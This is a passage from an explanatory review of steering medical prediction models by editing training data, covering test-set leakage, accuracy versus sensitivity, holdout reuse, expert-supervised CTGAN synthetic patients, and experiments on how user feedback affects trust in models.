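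### When the hard patients disappear

When a nurse lowers the upper age limit to 50, records of patients over 50 should be removed from the training data but kept in the test set. Removing them from the test set too can raise the score even if the model's predictions don't change.

Suppose the model is right about 123 of the 154 test patients, or 80%. Twenty-four of the 154 are over 50, and the model is right about only 14 of those. If the software removes the patients over 50 from the test set as well as the training data, the model is right about 109 of the remaining 130, or 84%. The dashboard would show a gain of four points even if the new model made the same predictions as the old one.

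Filtering can also change how common diabetes is among the test patients. If a new limit lowers the share of diabetic women from 35% to 20%, the accuracy of a model that always answers "no diabetes" rises from 65% to 80%.

Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the limits as a way to exclude patients from the training data, and in their later paper they also write of modifying the training data. They don't say in either paper whether the same limits apply to the test patients. Readers can check this in the source code, which the researchers have published. The check is worthwhile because a programmer can easily filter the test patients by mistake, by filtering the whole table before dividing it into training and test records.

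Randomly dividing the data again after the nurse removes some rows will also usually put different patients in the test set, so the old and new scores come from two different groups. With 154 patients in each group and a true accuracy of 80%, two equally good models would typically score about 4.6 points apart.

Some edits also have to be applied to the test records. If the user drops skin thickness, the new model doesn't use that column, and if an algorithm fills missing insulin values in the training data, missing values in new patients' records have to be filled the same way. The median used to fill them should come from the training records alone. But row deletions should apply only to the training data, because a clinic will still see patients like the ones deleted. Almost half of the women in the Pima data have no insulin measurement, and a score that leaves them out doesn't measure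 how well the model would do for such patients.

A narrower test set can still be appropriate when the model is meant for a narrower group. One EXMOS interviewee valued manual control because it could give more reliable results for a specific group of patients. If a clinic wants a model only for women under 50, it makes sense to test it only on them. The software should then show the restriction beside the score and block predictions for anyone 50 or older.

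### The less accurate model that misses fewer patients

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed case of diabetes and a false alarm, even when the test set is large and untouched. For example, two models might be tested on the same 100 patients, 35 of whom have diabetes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients found | 20 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 60 of 65 | 50 of 65 |
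| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 80% |
| Specificity | 92% | 77% |
| Diabetic patients missed | 15 | 7 |
| False alarms | 5 | 15 |

Model B finds eight more diabetic patients but also raises ten more false alarms. It is better if missing a patient is more than 10/8, or 1.25, times as bad as a false alarm. Most clinicians would probably prefer it for a first screening, because a false alarm leads to another blood test while a miss can leave the disease untreated, but they might not if a positive result led straight to treatment.

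A user who started with model A and produced model B would see the score fall by two points. Her attempt would count as a failure in the study, and her instructions to maximise accuracy would give her a reason to undo it. Automated rebalancing tends to cause this kind of change, because adding synthetic diabetic patients makes the model more likely to predict diabetes. The manual screen offered no synthetic records. The accuracy score may therefore have penalised one of the main corrections on the automated screen for having its intended effect.

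We cannot tell how often this happened, because Bhattacharya and colleagues measured the model's performance only by accuracy. Even where it did, that would not prove that rebalancing is worth using. Model A flags 25 patients and model B flags 43, so part of B's advantage in sensitivity comes from flagging more people. A fairer comparison would lower A's threshold until it also flags 43, then count how many diabetic patients each model finds. Andersen and colleagues showed that rebalancing did not make models better at ranking patients by risk in ten clinical datasets, which suggests that A might often find as many as B.

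The researchers leave open whether healthcare experts should prioritize higher accuracy or better data, but argue that AI specialists should help them balance the two. In the example, a more basic step would be to show sensitivity and specificity next to accuracy, and to agree before editing begins on how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Locking the test set

The usual protection against lucky scores is to divide the records into three sets. The model learns from the training set, the user checks her progress on the validation set, and she doesn't use the test set until she has finished. She can still overfit to the validation set by choosing a version that scored well on it by luck, but the final test will reveal this.

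Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, address two questions that the developers they worked with, mostly not computer scientists, often asked: how large the validation and test sets have to be. For a test set used once, they give a standard formula,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of test records, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error in the measured accuracy, and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of a larger error. To measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, both are 0.05, and $n$ comes to 738. The whole Pima table has 768 rows.

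Repeated use requires more patients, and the number depends on what the user learns between edits. The table uses the same tolerance for all the models in each case.

| Use of the test data | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| One model | 738 |
| Five models, all chosen in advance | 1,060 |
| Five edits, where the user learns only whether each one raised the score | 1,425 |
| Five edits, where she sees each score to the nearest percentage point | 4,432 |
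| Five edits, each tested on new patients | 5,300 in total |

The third row comes from counting the models she could reach. She makes her first edit before getting any feedback. After each edit there are two possible answers, "higher" or "not higher", and she may react differently to each. Five edits can therefore lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different models, and the test set has to be large enough to evaluate all 31. If she sees whole percentages instead, there are 101 possible answers after each edit, and the number of possible models rises to about 105 million. The number of patients required grows much more slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

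These are worst-case guarantees, and an ordinary user who isn't trying to exploit the test set will usually do less damage. They also concern each model's accuracy, while the difference between two similar models is easier to measure. Even so, the table shows that giving the user less detail about her results is an easy way to make a test set last longer.

Hubis and colleagues built a system around this idea. Developers can study the validation set freely, but the test set is encrypted and only the people who label the data can decrypt it. For each new version, the system shows developers one of five signals, each standing for a rough range of the gap between the validation and test results. When the system can no longer guarantee that the test set represents new cases, it prompts for a new one. According to Hubis and colleagues, this can take a tenth as many test records as collecting a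 new test set for every version.

A hospital might still find it hard to provide new records. For a five-year outcome like the one in the Pima data, a new test set would require either old records that nobody has used or a five-year wait.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to use the same hidden data many times. Software compares a result on the data the analyst can see with the result on the hidden data. When the two are similar, it essentially returns the visible result, which reveals very little about the hidden records. When they differ, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. The paper supports the method with a mathematical proof and a simple experiment on artificial data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that each noisy result still leaks some information, so the method can handle only a limited number of ideas whose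 visible and hidden results differ. That limit grows with the square of the number of hidden records, so the method offers little help to someone with only 154 patients.

For a small table, reducing the noise is more practical. The software could divide the 768 records into five parts and train five models after each edit, testing each model on the part it has not seen. The edit would remove patients only from the parts used for training, so every patient would still be tested once. If the old and new models disagreed on about one patient in ten, as before, the accuracy difference typically caused by chance would fall from 2.5 points to 1.1. A user who tried many versions could still pick one that scored best by chance, so the final choice would also need to be checked on a locked test set.

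A locked test set from the same source also shares the faults of the training data. Suppose a clinic mostly skipped the insulin test for women who looked healthy and recorded each missing result as zero. The model could learn that zero means healthy and would do well on both the training and test sets, then fail at another clinic that leaves the field blank. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend testing such a system thoroughly on representative data before deploying it widely, and continuing to check it afterwards. To reveal this kind of error, the test data would have to come from a different source.

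### Results for each group, and warnings

Overall accuracy can stay high even when a model fails badly on a small group. After Koh and Liang deleted the records of 20 children from the training data, the model's errors affected too few patients to lower overall accuracy much, but separate results for children would have shown the errors immediately.

Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend filters that let users select groups of patients on both the dashboard and the editing page. A modest extension would show sensitivity and specificity for the selected group before and after each edit, but the figures would be rough. If the model is right about 14 of 24 older patients, its accuracy for that group is 58%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The screen should show the number of patients and the margin of error so that users don't mistake random variation for a real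 change.

Bhattacharya and colleagues don't say how large a change has to be to trigger their "data guardrails". The EXMOS guidelines propose a warning when the number of records falls sharply. Deleting the 20 children would not have triggered it, because the total hardly changed. It would have triggered a warning that also checked the size of each group, because the deletion removed most of the patients under ten. Such a warning works before retraining and doesn't use up any test data.

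### A history of edits can help or mislead

Bhattacharya and colleagues want the history of edits to work like GitHub, a service that programmers use to keep every version of their code. Users could track, reverse, and audit each change. That would help a nurse who discovers after six edits that the second one removed the wrong patients from the data.

Rollback also makes it easier to pick a lucky score, as the EXMOS instructions encouraged people to do. The history should therefore record how many versions the user tried, including abandoned ones, because a three-point gain on the first attempt is better evidence than the same gain on the fifteenth. The history should also let the user give a reason for each edit, such as "blood pressure of zero means that nobody measured it", which a colleague can check without looking at the score.

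Reasons for each change would be particularly useful to a review panel like the one in the EXMOS guidelines. The participant who proposed the panel thought it should try out each change to see whether it helps. But if the panel tries 30 proposals on the same test patients, some will raise the score by chance, just as they would if an individual tried them. The panel would do better to judge the medical reason for each change before looking at the validation score.

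Bhattacharya and colleagues expect groups to make fewer errors and know more than individuals, and to share the mental effort. They want AI specialists in the sessions, who would notice different faults than the clinicians would. A nurse can object that a limit excludes ordinary patients, while a specialist is more likely to ask whether the software also filtered the test set.

The researchers have not tested peer approval, specialist review, warnings or a full version history with healthcare workers. A simple experiment would be to plant harmful edits among sensible ones and measure how many of each a panel rejects when it can see the accuracy score and when it can't. It would also show how long the reviews take, which matters because senior clinicians have little spare time.

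### Edits that do harm on purpose

Bhattacharya and colleagues warn of deliberate manipulation, which users can do with the sliders, without programming. Suppose a manager wants to spend less on follow-up tests. He lowers the upper limit for glucose, which removes mostly diabetic women from the training data. Diabetes is then rarer in the data, so the new model flags fewer patients. A nurse who mistakes high readings for measurement errors could make the same edit in good faith.

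The accuracy score may not reveal either of them. If the edit turned model B into model A, the dashboard would show a rise from 78% to 80%, while the model missed eight more diabetic patients in every hundred people tested. A locked test set would confirm the rise, because it is real. To catch the edit, a reviewer would need to see the drop in sensitivity, or an entry in the history showing who removed the high glucose readings and why. The manager must also have no access to the test records or the history, because he could edit them to hide what he had done.

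## Can experts supervise the generation of synthetic data?

The steering experiments compared people who edited the data by hand with people who accepted an algorithm's corrections. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) tested an approach between these two, in which healthcare workers told an algorithm what kinds of synthetic patients to generate, then checked the results before the model learned from them.

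The aim was to reduce representation bias, which occurs when the training data have too few records from some groups for the model to predict well for them. The best remedy is to collect more real records. When that isn't feasible, developers often generate synthetic ones.

### Counting who is in the data

Bhattacharya and colleagues measured representation in two ways. The representation rate of a group $g$ is its number of records divided by that of the largest group for the same variable:

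$$r_g = \frac{n_g}{\max_h n_h}$$

Coverage is the minimum number of records each group should have. In one example, a table of 900 patients has a minimum of 200 per group.

| Severity | Patients | Representation rate | At least 200 records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 500/500 = 1.0 | yes |
| Moderate | 150 | 150/500 = 0.3 | no |
| Severe | 250 | 250/500 = 0.5 | yes |

Fifty more moderate cases would be enough for coverage. Raising every rate to 1.0 would take 350 more moderate and 250 more severe cases, making 40% of the table synthetic. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), the survey from which the researchers took both measures, notes that equal-sized groups are rare in practice.

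Both measures only count records, so adding an absurd synthetic patient improves them as much as adding a realistic one. They can also miss gaps when users look at one variable at a time, as users did in this study. Suppose a table has 490 men over 50, 490 women under 50, 10 men under 50 and 10 women over 50. Sex and age each have perfect representation rates, but the model has only 10 women over 50 to learn from. The survey's definition of coverage can be applied to combinations of variables, such as sex and age.

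### How CTGAN generates a patient

The study used CTGAN, which was designed for tables that mix numbers and categories (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019, *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*). CTGAN trains two neural networks, a generator that produces records and a critic that estimates how much they differ from real ones. SMOTE instead places each new record on a line between two real patients.

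1. The software looks for clusters in each numerical column and rewrites each value as a cluster and a position within it. Suppose glucose has a cluster centred on 9 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 2. A value of 11 becomes that cluster plus the number (11 − 9)/(4 × 2) = 0.25.
2. It picks a categorical column at random, then a category from that column, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's frequency. If 100 of 4,303 patients are heavy drinkers and the column has only two categories, ordinary sampling would pick a heavy drinker 2.3% of the time. With logarithms, the figure is 36%.
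3. The generator receives random numbers and the chosen category, and produces a record. Training penalises it if the record is not in that category.
4. The critic receives real and generated records from the category, ten at a time. Grouping them makes it easier to detect a generator that produces the same few patients over and over.
5. Training adjusts the critic to separate real from generated records better, and the generator to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the software can produce new patients by giving the generator new random numbers.

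The logarithms ensure that training doesn't neglect the heavy drinkers, but the data still includes only the same 100 people. If none of them is over 70, the generator has no examples of heavy drinkers over 70 to learn from.

Bhattacharya and colleagues chose CTGAN because it is fast and, in their view, produces relatively few faulty records. Later evidence is less favourable. In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) took a diabetes dataset of 1,879 patients, replaced the real training data with synthetic records, and tested the resulting random forests on real patients. The results table includes TVAE, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with CTGAN, and BayesBoost, which models the dependencies between variables as a network of probabilities. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance.

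| Training data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 0.906 | 0.951 |
| BayesBoost | 0.882 | 0.947 |
| TVAE | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| CTGAN | 0.545 | 0.500 |

CTGAN had lost everything the model needed to predict diabetes. It did much better on a heart attack table with 10,000 records, where accuracy was 0.889 with synthetic data and 0.914 with real data. Alattal and colleagues used default settings, and adding synthetic records to real ones is less risky than replacing the real ones. Still, the results show that CTGAN can fail badly on a medical table of moderate size, so someone should check its output.

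### Limits beforehand, edits afterwards

The ideas for the screen come from an earlier paper, *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024). The researchers held half-hour sessions with five healthcare workers in Maribor, who helped design a clickable mock-up. All five were keen to take part in debiasing, but there was no working model, so the researchers could not test whether their involvement would help. Most asked to see the gaps in the data and set the limits in the same view, and the researchers changed the design accordingly.

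In the finished software, the user looks for groups with few records or low accuracy, then chooses the variables, ranges and number of patients to generate. In the design paper's example, an expert asks for 50 diabetic patients aged 50 to 60 with high cholesterol and high blood pressure. A warning appears if the user requests far more records than a very small group can support.

CTGAN's output appears in a table that she can sort and filter. She can delete a patient, or change a value and see how the current model's prediction changes. The screen also shows the model's confidence in each prediction, its accuracy on the new records and a quality score for those records. Before the model is retrained, she sees a warning about how her choices may have introduced new bias, and she can undo them or start again.

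The researchers' standard example of a faulty record is a patient with a body mass index below 18 who is listed as obese. A nurse would notice this error, but a one-line rule would also detect it. Their other example, high cholesterol with unusually low blood pressure, is harder to judge because some real patients have both. An expert who deletes every such record makes the data tidier but less realistic.

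Using the current model to check new records is also partly circular. The model is likely to be weakest on groups with few records, so when its prediction disagrees with a synthetic patient's label, the model may be wrong. One participant found that the estimated scores were low for patients generated from very small categories and improved after she edited the values. She may have corrected real errors or made the patients resemble those the model already handled well. A practitioner interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) noted the same circularity in his team's practice of using the model's own confidence to check its output.

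### Thirty-five healthcare workers and a grid search

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other healthcare workers through Prolific and paid them $25 an hour. Participants needed at least six months' experience with diabetic patients and had to pass a screening questionnaire, but the researchers did not check their credentials individually. After watching tutorial videos and completing a trust questionnaire, participants had up to 30 minutes to improve representation without harming accuracy or data quality. They could generate data and retrain the model repeatedly.

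The model, built with LightGBM, started at about 93% accuracy. It used 4,303 records with 17 predictor variables, and the researchers cite a study of 211,833 Chinese adults as the source. According to *Data from: Association of body mass index and age with incident diabetes* (2018), only 2% of those adults developed diabetes. Always predicting "no diabetes" would be right for 98% of them, so 93% is a good score only if the 4,303 records include a much larger share of people with diabetes.

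Of the 35 participants, 31 improved both measures of representation. The representation rate rose by about 4% on average and the coverage score by about 6%. Twenty-four participants raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1% on average, and the other 11 ended with the original accuracy.

That last result is surprisingly neat, because at most four of the 11 had left representation unchanged. At least seven therefore retrained the model on different data and got the same accuracy as before. If the test set was a fifth of the records, or about 861 patients, one changed prediction would move the score by 0.12 points. Rounding may explain some of these ties. Or the analysis may have used each person's best score and counted the original model as one of the attempts, in which case nobody's score could have fallen below the original model's.

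For comparison, the researchers ran a grid search, which tries combinations of settings from a fixed list. It chose the CTGAN settings that gave the best representation, without any expert's help. The resulting model reached 93.8%, 0.86 points above the original. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that participants averaged 1.3% more than this (p = 0.001).

The true lead over the grid search was probably about half the reported 1.3 points. If 24 people gained 2.1 points and 11 gained nothing, the average gain was 1.4 points. The grid search gained 0.86, which is more than the 11 gained and only 0.6 below the average. The reported 1.3 is close to the lead of the 24 alone (2.1 − 0.86 = 1.24). The test statistics also support the smaller figure. Comparing participants' scores with the original accuracy gave t = 7.35, and comparing them with the grid search gave t = 3.3. Both tests should have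 the same standard error, which must therefore be 0.86/(7.35 − 3.3) = 0.21 points. The lead is then 3.3 × 0.21, or 0.7 points.

### Was the program a fair rival?

The grid search was a weak baseline because it maximised representation, while the researchers judged it on accuracy. Participants also saw the accuracy after each retraining and could try again, which tends to raise the score by luck, although the researchers' own guidelines call for a final evaluation on untouched data.

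The researchers also don't compare the two on representation, the only thing the program was built to maximise. With no limit on the number of synthetic records, a program should score very well on a measure that only counts them.

A stronger automated method for comparison would choose its settings by accuracy on separate validation records, discard synthetic patients that break simple medical rules, and test other generators, such as BayesBoost. The comparison should also include giving more weight to real patients from small groups, a standard method that creates no implausible patients. If experts still did better, it would be more convincing that their knowledge was the reason.

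The study also had no human control group. A group of laypeople using the same screen would have shown how much of the gain came from medical knowledge, and a group of experts who could set limits but not edit the output would have shown whether the editing was worth the effort. The study does show that healthcare workers can direct CTGAN without lowering overall accuracy, at least on this table. Bhattacharya and colleagues say they did not set out to prove domain experts superior to AI experts.

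A more serious gap is that the results cover overall accuracy and the number of records, but not how well the final models predicted for the groups that had been too small, even though the exercise was meant to improve those predictions.

### What medical knowledge contributed

Participants who raised the model's accuracy made over 28% more edits to diagnostic measures, such as glucose and cholesterol, than those who did not. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that CTGAN made more mistakes in these columns and that correcting them improved the model. This is plausible, but participants chose which columns to edit, and the successful ones may have differed in other ways.

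They may have edited more. The researchers report that the two groups made a similar number of edits (U = 11, p = 0.841), but these figures can't come from comparing 24 people with 11, because a U of 11 would then indicate a very large difference. The figures exactly fit a comparison of two sets of five values, perhaps averages for different types of variable.

Changing synthetic glucose values to match the labels could also raise the accuracy mostly by teaching the model the definition of diabetes. In the Chinese study, a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more counted as diabetes, so this would happen if the table includes the reading that led to the diagnosis.

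In 90% of pairs, participants with more than five years' experience of diabetic patients had higher representation rates than those with less than three. Physicians scored higher than nurses in 79% of pairs. Physicians selected all types of variable about equally, while nurses paid less attention to diagnostic measures. But an overall representation score rises when participants spread the new records across many variables, whether or not that choice is medically sensible.

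The people who knew most about diabetes balanced the table best, but the final accuracy of the predictors did not differ significantly by role or experience (p = 0.18 and 0.935).

### More typical than real patients?

Although participants had instructions to protect data quality, the overall quality score fell. The data had fewer outliers after debiasing, but the variables were more strongly correlated, which the software counts as a fault. The evidence for this increase is not strong, because the reported p-value of 0.036 appears to be one-sided and a two-sided test gives about 0.08.

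Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the increase may be an improvement because the experts restored natural correlations that were missing from the training data. Diabetic patients often have both a high body mass index and high blood pressure, and the experts corrected synthetic patients who did not fit such patterns. One expert described changing records that combined a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure.

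But the original training data came from 4,303 real patients. In a sample that large, chance would typically shift a correlation by only about 0.015, so it could hardly hide a strong natural correlation. The way patients were selected for the table could have hidden one, and the researchers could check this by calculating the same correlations in the full, public Chinese dataset. If the correlations are no stronger there, the experts were making synthetic patients more typical than real ones. The researchers also suggest that users could later remove correlated variables, which would make little sense if the correlations were what improved the data.

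Experts' sense of what looks real can mislead them. In *Patient-Zero* (2025), four senior physicians judged whether written patient records came from a human or an AI. They mistook 25% of the real records for AI output, apparently because these were incomplete or badly organised. Judging tables of numbers is a different task, but the same habit would lead an expert to "correct" the data of an unusual but possible patient.

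### Trust and workload

Average trust in the system was about 7% higher after the task. The reported p-value of 0.009 is one-sided, but the rise is still significant in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.02). Trust was correlated with participants' representation rates (r = 0.4), which could mean people trusted the system more when they had done well at the task. The study had no comparison group, so the rise could also come from half an hour's practice with the software.

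The average combines groups that responded differently. Trust rose clearly among the nine most experienced participants but seems to have fallen among the 15 least experienced. The fall is easy to miss because the paper reports only a one-sided p-value of 0.97 for that group. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. The rises among physicians and nurses, which the researchers call significant, also narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in two-sided tests.

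A fall in trust may be reasonable after seeing how unbalanced the data are and how poor some of the synthetic patients look. One participant was "a bit sceptical about fully relying on its help" and wanted an experienced clinician to back up the system's output. Others said that checking and correcting the new records made them more confident.

Participants reported slightly elevated mental demand, effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. In written answers, they asked for a view of specific patient groups because comparing variables one at a time was difficult. Some wanted to ask a chatbot about a group instead. Participants also wanted to choose which groups mattered most, since, as one put it, "It is not realistic to expect that all the sub-categories will be balanced".

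### Too many patients to check

When participants requested more synthetic patients than the selected group had real ones, the current model's accuracy on the new records dropped. Some of that drop may reflect the model's weakness on small groups, but these batches also contained many outliers and abnormal records, which took more work to correct.

Some participants generated over 50,000 records, which would make up at least 92% of the training data once added to the original table. Reading them all at five seconds each would take 69 hours, and the half hour allowed was only enough for 360. The software slowed down, and its filters were not good enough to find the faulty records. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend a strict upper limit on how many records users can generate.

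A limit would help, but even 2,000 records are too many for a busy nurse to read one by one. Participants asked for software that flags suspicious records and summarises their problems. An expert could write a rule once, for example that the obesity category must match the body mass index, and let the program apply it to every record. She could then spend her time on unusual records that she can't check with a rule.

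## Does editing the training data change how far people trust the model?

In the steering studies, editing the data did not clearly lower healthcare workers' trust in the model. Trust did not differ significantly between the EXMOS dashboards, hardly changed in the 74-person study, and rose by about 7% in *Explanatory Debiasing*. Other experiments, mostly with people recruited online, had much more mixed results. In one, people who corrected a model's mistakes trusted it less, and in several others, people who could adjust a model's predictions used it more. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things as trust.

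### Attitude, estimate and behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Many adapt Madsen and Gregor's scales, which divide trust in a computer into perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Researchers can also ask people how often they think the model is right, because people who underestimate a model's accuracy tend to trust it less, or observe whether people follow its advice.

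People often reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and of the US Military Academy identified aeroplanes with advice that was sometimes wrong. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and made this mistake more often than they accepted wrong advice.

More trust is an improvement only if the model's accuracy justifies it. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 patients has diabetes and is right about 80 of them. For each patient, two nurses each decide whether to accept the prediction or give the opposite answer.

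| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All predictions accepted | 90 | 80 |
| Patients judged correctly | 74 | 92 |

Nurse A follows the model more often and would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire, but she does worse than she would have by accepting every prediction. Nurse B trusts the model selectively and does much better than either the model or Nurse A.

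Editing the data can change how much trust the model deserves. If an edit lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, a nurse whose trust stays the same now trusts it too much. The steering studies measured trust only by questionnaire, so they can't show whether participants became more like Nurse A or Nurse B.

### Correcting boxes around faces

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to trust a model more if it improved after they had corrected it, and less if it did not. They asked 153 workers on Mechanical Turk to review boxes presented as the output of a face detector. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put mistakes in 18 of the 90 pictures, either boxing something that wasn't a face or leaving a face without a box.

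Participants saw three rounds of 30 pictures. About half corrected each of the model's mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the model would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The others only marked the model's output for each picture as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers afterwards. In each group, some people saw the model's accuracy rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, some saw it fall from 90% to 70%, and some saw it stay at 80%.

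After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. At the end, they rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that the system performs reliably, that its output is as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The third statement is an odd measure of trust, because a system can be easy to follow and still perform badly.

People who corrected the boxes gave lower accuracy estimates and trust ratings (p < 0.01 for both). The difference in trust was a little under half a standard deviation and did not detectably depend on whether the system got better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes more easily after spending time and effort fixing them, and soon forget the pictures that needed no work.

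But the two groups differed in more than the corrections. Only the people who corrected boxes believed the system was learning from them, and only they had to sit through the pauses. Someone who has just spent several minutes teaching a system may well judge its next mistake more harshly.

### Belief or effort?

Six years later, the same team tried to separate these causes in three experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). The first used the face pictures again, with 107 participants and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some participants corrected boxes, and others only marked pictures as right or wrong. Within each group, some believed the system was updating and others did not.

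Believing in the updates made no significant difference to any of the measures. But this is a weak test, because the people who were supposed to believe in them gave an average rating of only 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

Correcting boxes made people judge the system's change over the session more negatively, but this effect was barely significant (p ≈ 0.0495). Correcting boxes had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. For estimated accuracy, the paper reports a p-value of 0.050, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.057. Correcting for multiple comparisons across the three measures would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and none of the results would meet it.

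According to the paper's abstract, however, feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in the task with objectively correct answers, whether or not the system improved. The introduction and conclusion make similar statements. The new experiment can't show that the effect occurs regardless of improvement, because every participant saw the same constant accuracy. That claim and the claim about trust both rest on the 2020 experiment.

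The new experiment also reuses data from the old one, so the two aren't independent. Honeycutt and colleagues collected new data for only two of the four groups. The other two groups, people who corrected boxes and believed in the updates and people who did neither, came from the 2020 experiment and probably make up about half of the 107 participants. Even with this overlap, the two analyses found effects on different measures.

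| Effect of correcting boxes on | 2020 (153 people) | 2026 (107 people, some from 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | lower | not significant |
| Estimated accuracy | lower | not significant |
| Judgement of how the system changed | not significant | more negative |

The smaller experiment doesn't refute the earlier one. Even if correcting boxes lowers trust by as much as it seemed to in 2020, a study of 107 people would have only slightly more than a 60% chance of detecting the effect. The effect may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests.

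### Choosing words instead of boxes

In the other two experiments, participants reviewed a real classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Beside each passage, they saw the five words that had contributed most to the classifier's decision. Honeycutt and colleagues had deliberately made three words count as evidence for the wrong subject, so that "hardware", for instance, counted towards history. The classifier was 80% accurate in each of the three rounds of 15 passages.

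One group gave the model no feedback. A second group corrected the topic and rated the relevance of the five words. A third also edited the list, picking the words they thought should matter most. The last two groups believed the model was updating between rounds, but the researchers never retrained it on anyone's feedback.

The second experiment had 144 participants from Mechanical Turk. The type of feedback had no significant effect on their trust (p = 0.43) or their estimates of the model's accuracy (p = 0.39). In all three groups, the accuracy estimates rose with each round, although the model stayed the same. With the faces, accuracy estimates had fallen between the first round and the last.

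All participants had seen the passages in the same order, so the later passages might have made a better impression. The third experiment therefore varied the order of the rounds, with 94 computer science students. The type of feedback again made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.23) or estimated accuracy (p = 0.42). Participants still thought the model had improved, but the rise in their accuracy estimates was much smaller. Differences between rounds explained about 17% of the variation in the estimates in the second experiment and only 4.5% in the third. The fixed order may have caused much of the original rise, though the two experiments also had different participants.

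Honeycutt and colleagues think the contrast with the face task comes from the kind of judgment each task requires. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting a box means fixing a faulty system's mistake. Which five words best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list feels more like teaching the system to think as you do.

However, feedback had no significant effect on trust in any of the three 2026 experiments, with faces or with words, so there was hardly any contrast in trust to explain. Correcting boxes significantly affected only how people judged the system's change, and the paper reports no answers to that question for the textbook passages. People who gave the model no feedback, and had no reason to think they were shaping it, also perceived an improvement, so a feeling of control can't explain their judgment.

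The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in more than subjectivity. Unlike the face task, the textbook task included an explanation for every decision, and its mistakes may also have been harder to spot.

### People use a model more when they can adjust it

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that people rely more on an algorithm when they have some control over it. Algorithm aversion is their name for people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know is imperfect, even when it does better than they do. In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts. A statistical model was available, and participants knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

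Before starting, most participants had to choose between using the model and relying entirely on their own forecasts. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

The amount by which people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they could adjust them at all. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust forecasts by 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by only 2.

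In a third study, with 818 people, some participants first made ten forecasts that they could adjust, while others had to accept the model's forecasts as they were. When they then chose a method for ten more, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12% of the others. So a little control made some people willing to do without it. (The people with the fixed model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how bad theirs would have been.)

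Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and a model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Charts showing how the model used each variable made no significant difference; 63.9% chose it with the charts and 60.2% without them.

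This is stronger evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire, because people's earnings depended on the choice. The extra reliance was also mostly justified. In the last round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who used only their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used only the model's. People who could change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the model (17.9), while those who could change them freely did worse (20.3).

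A nurse who makes a bad edit to the training data, though, can spoil the predictions for every patient, whereas a bad adjustment by Dietvorst and colleagues' participants spoiled only one forecast, because they didn't change the model itself. The second study is also a warning for designers of steering software. If being able to move a forecast by two percentiles makes people much more willing to use a model, a slider that does almost nothing might have the same effect, and people would then rely more on a model that hadn't improved.

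### Hockey, baseball and frustration

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) examined feedback and explanations together. In each of two experiments, 180 people from Mechanical Turk reviewed 20 emails that a model had labelled as about hockey or baseball. Some participants saw the three words that had influenced the model most, and others saw no explanation. Some could not give the model feedback, some corrected or confirmed its labels, and some told it which three words it should have used.

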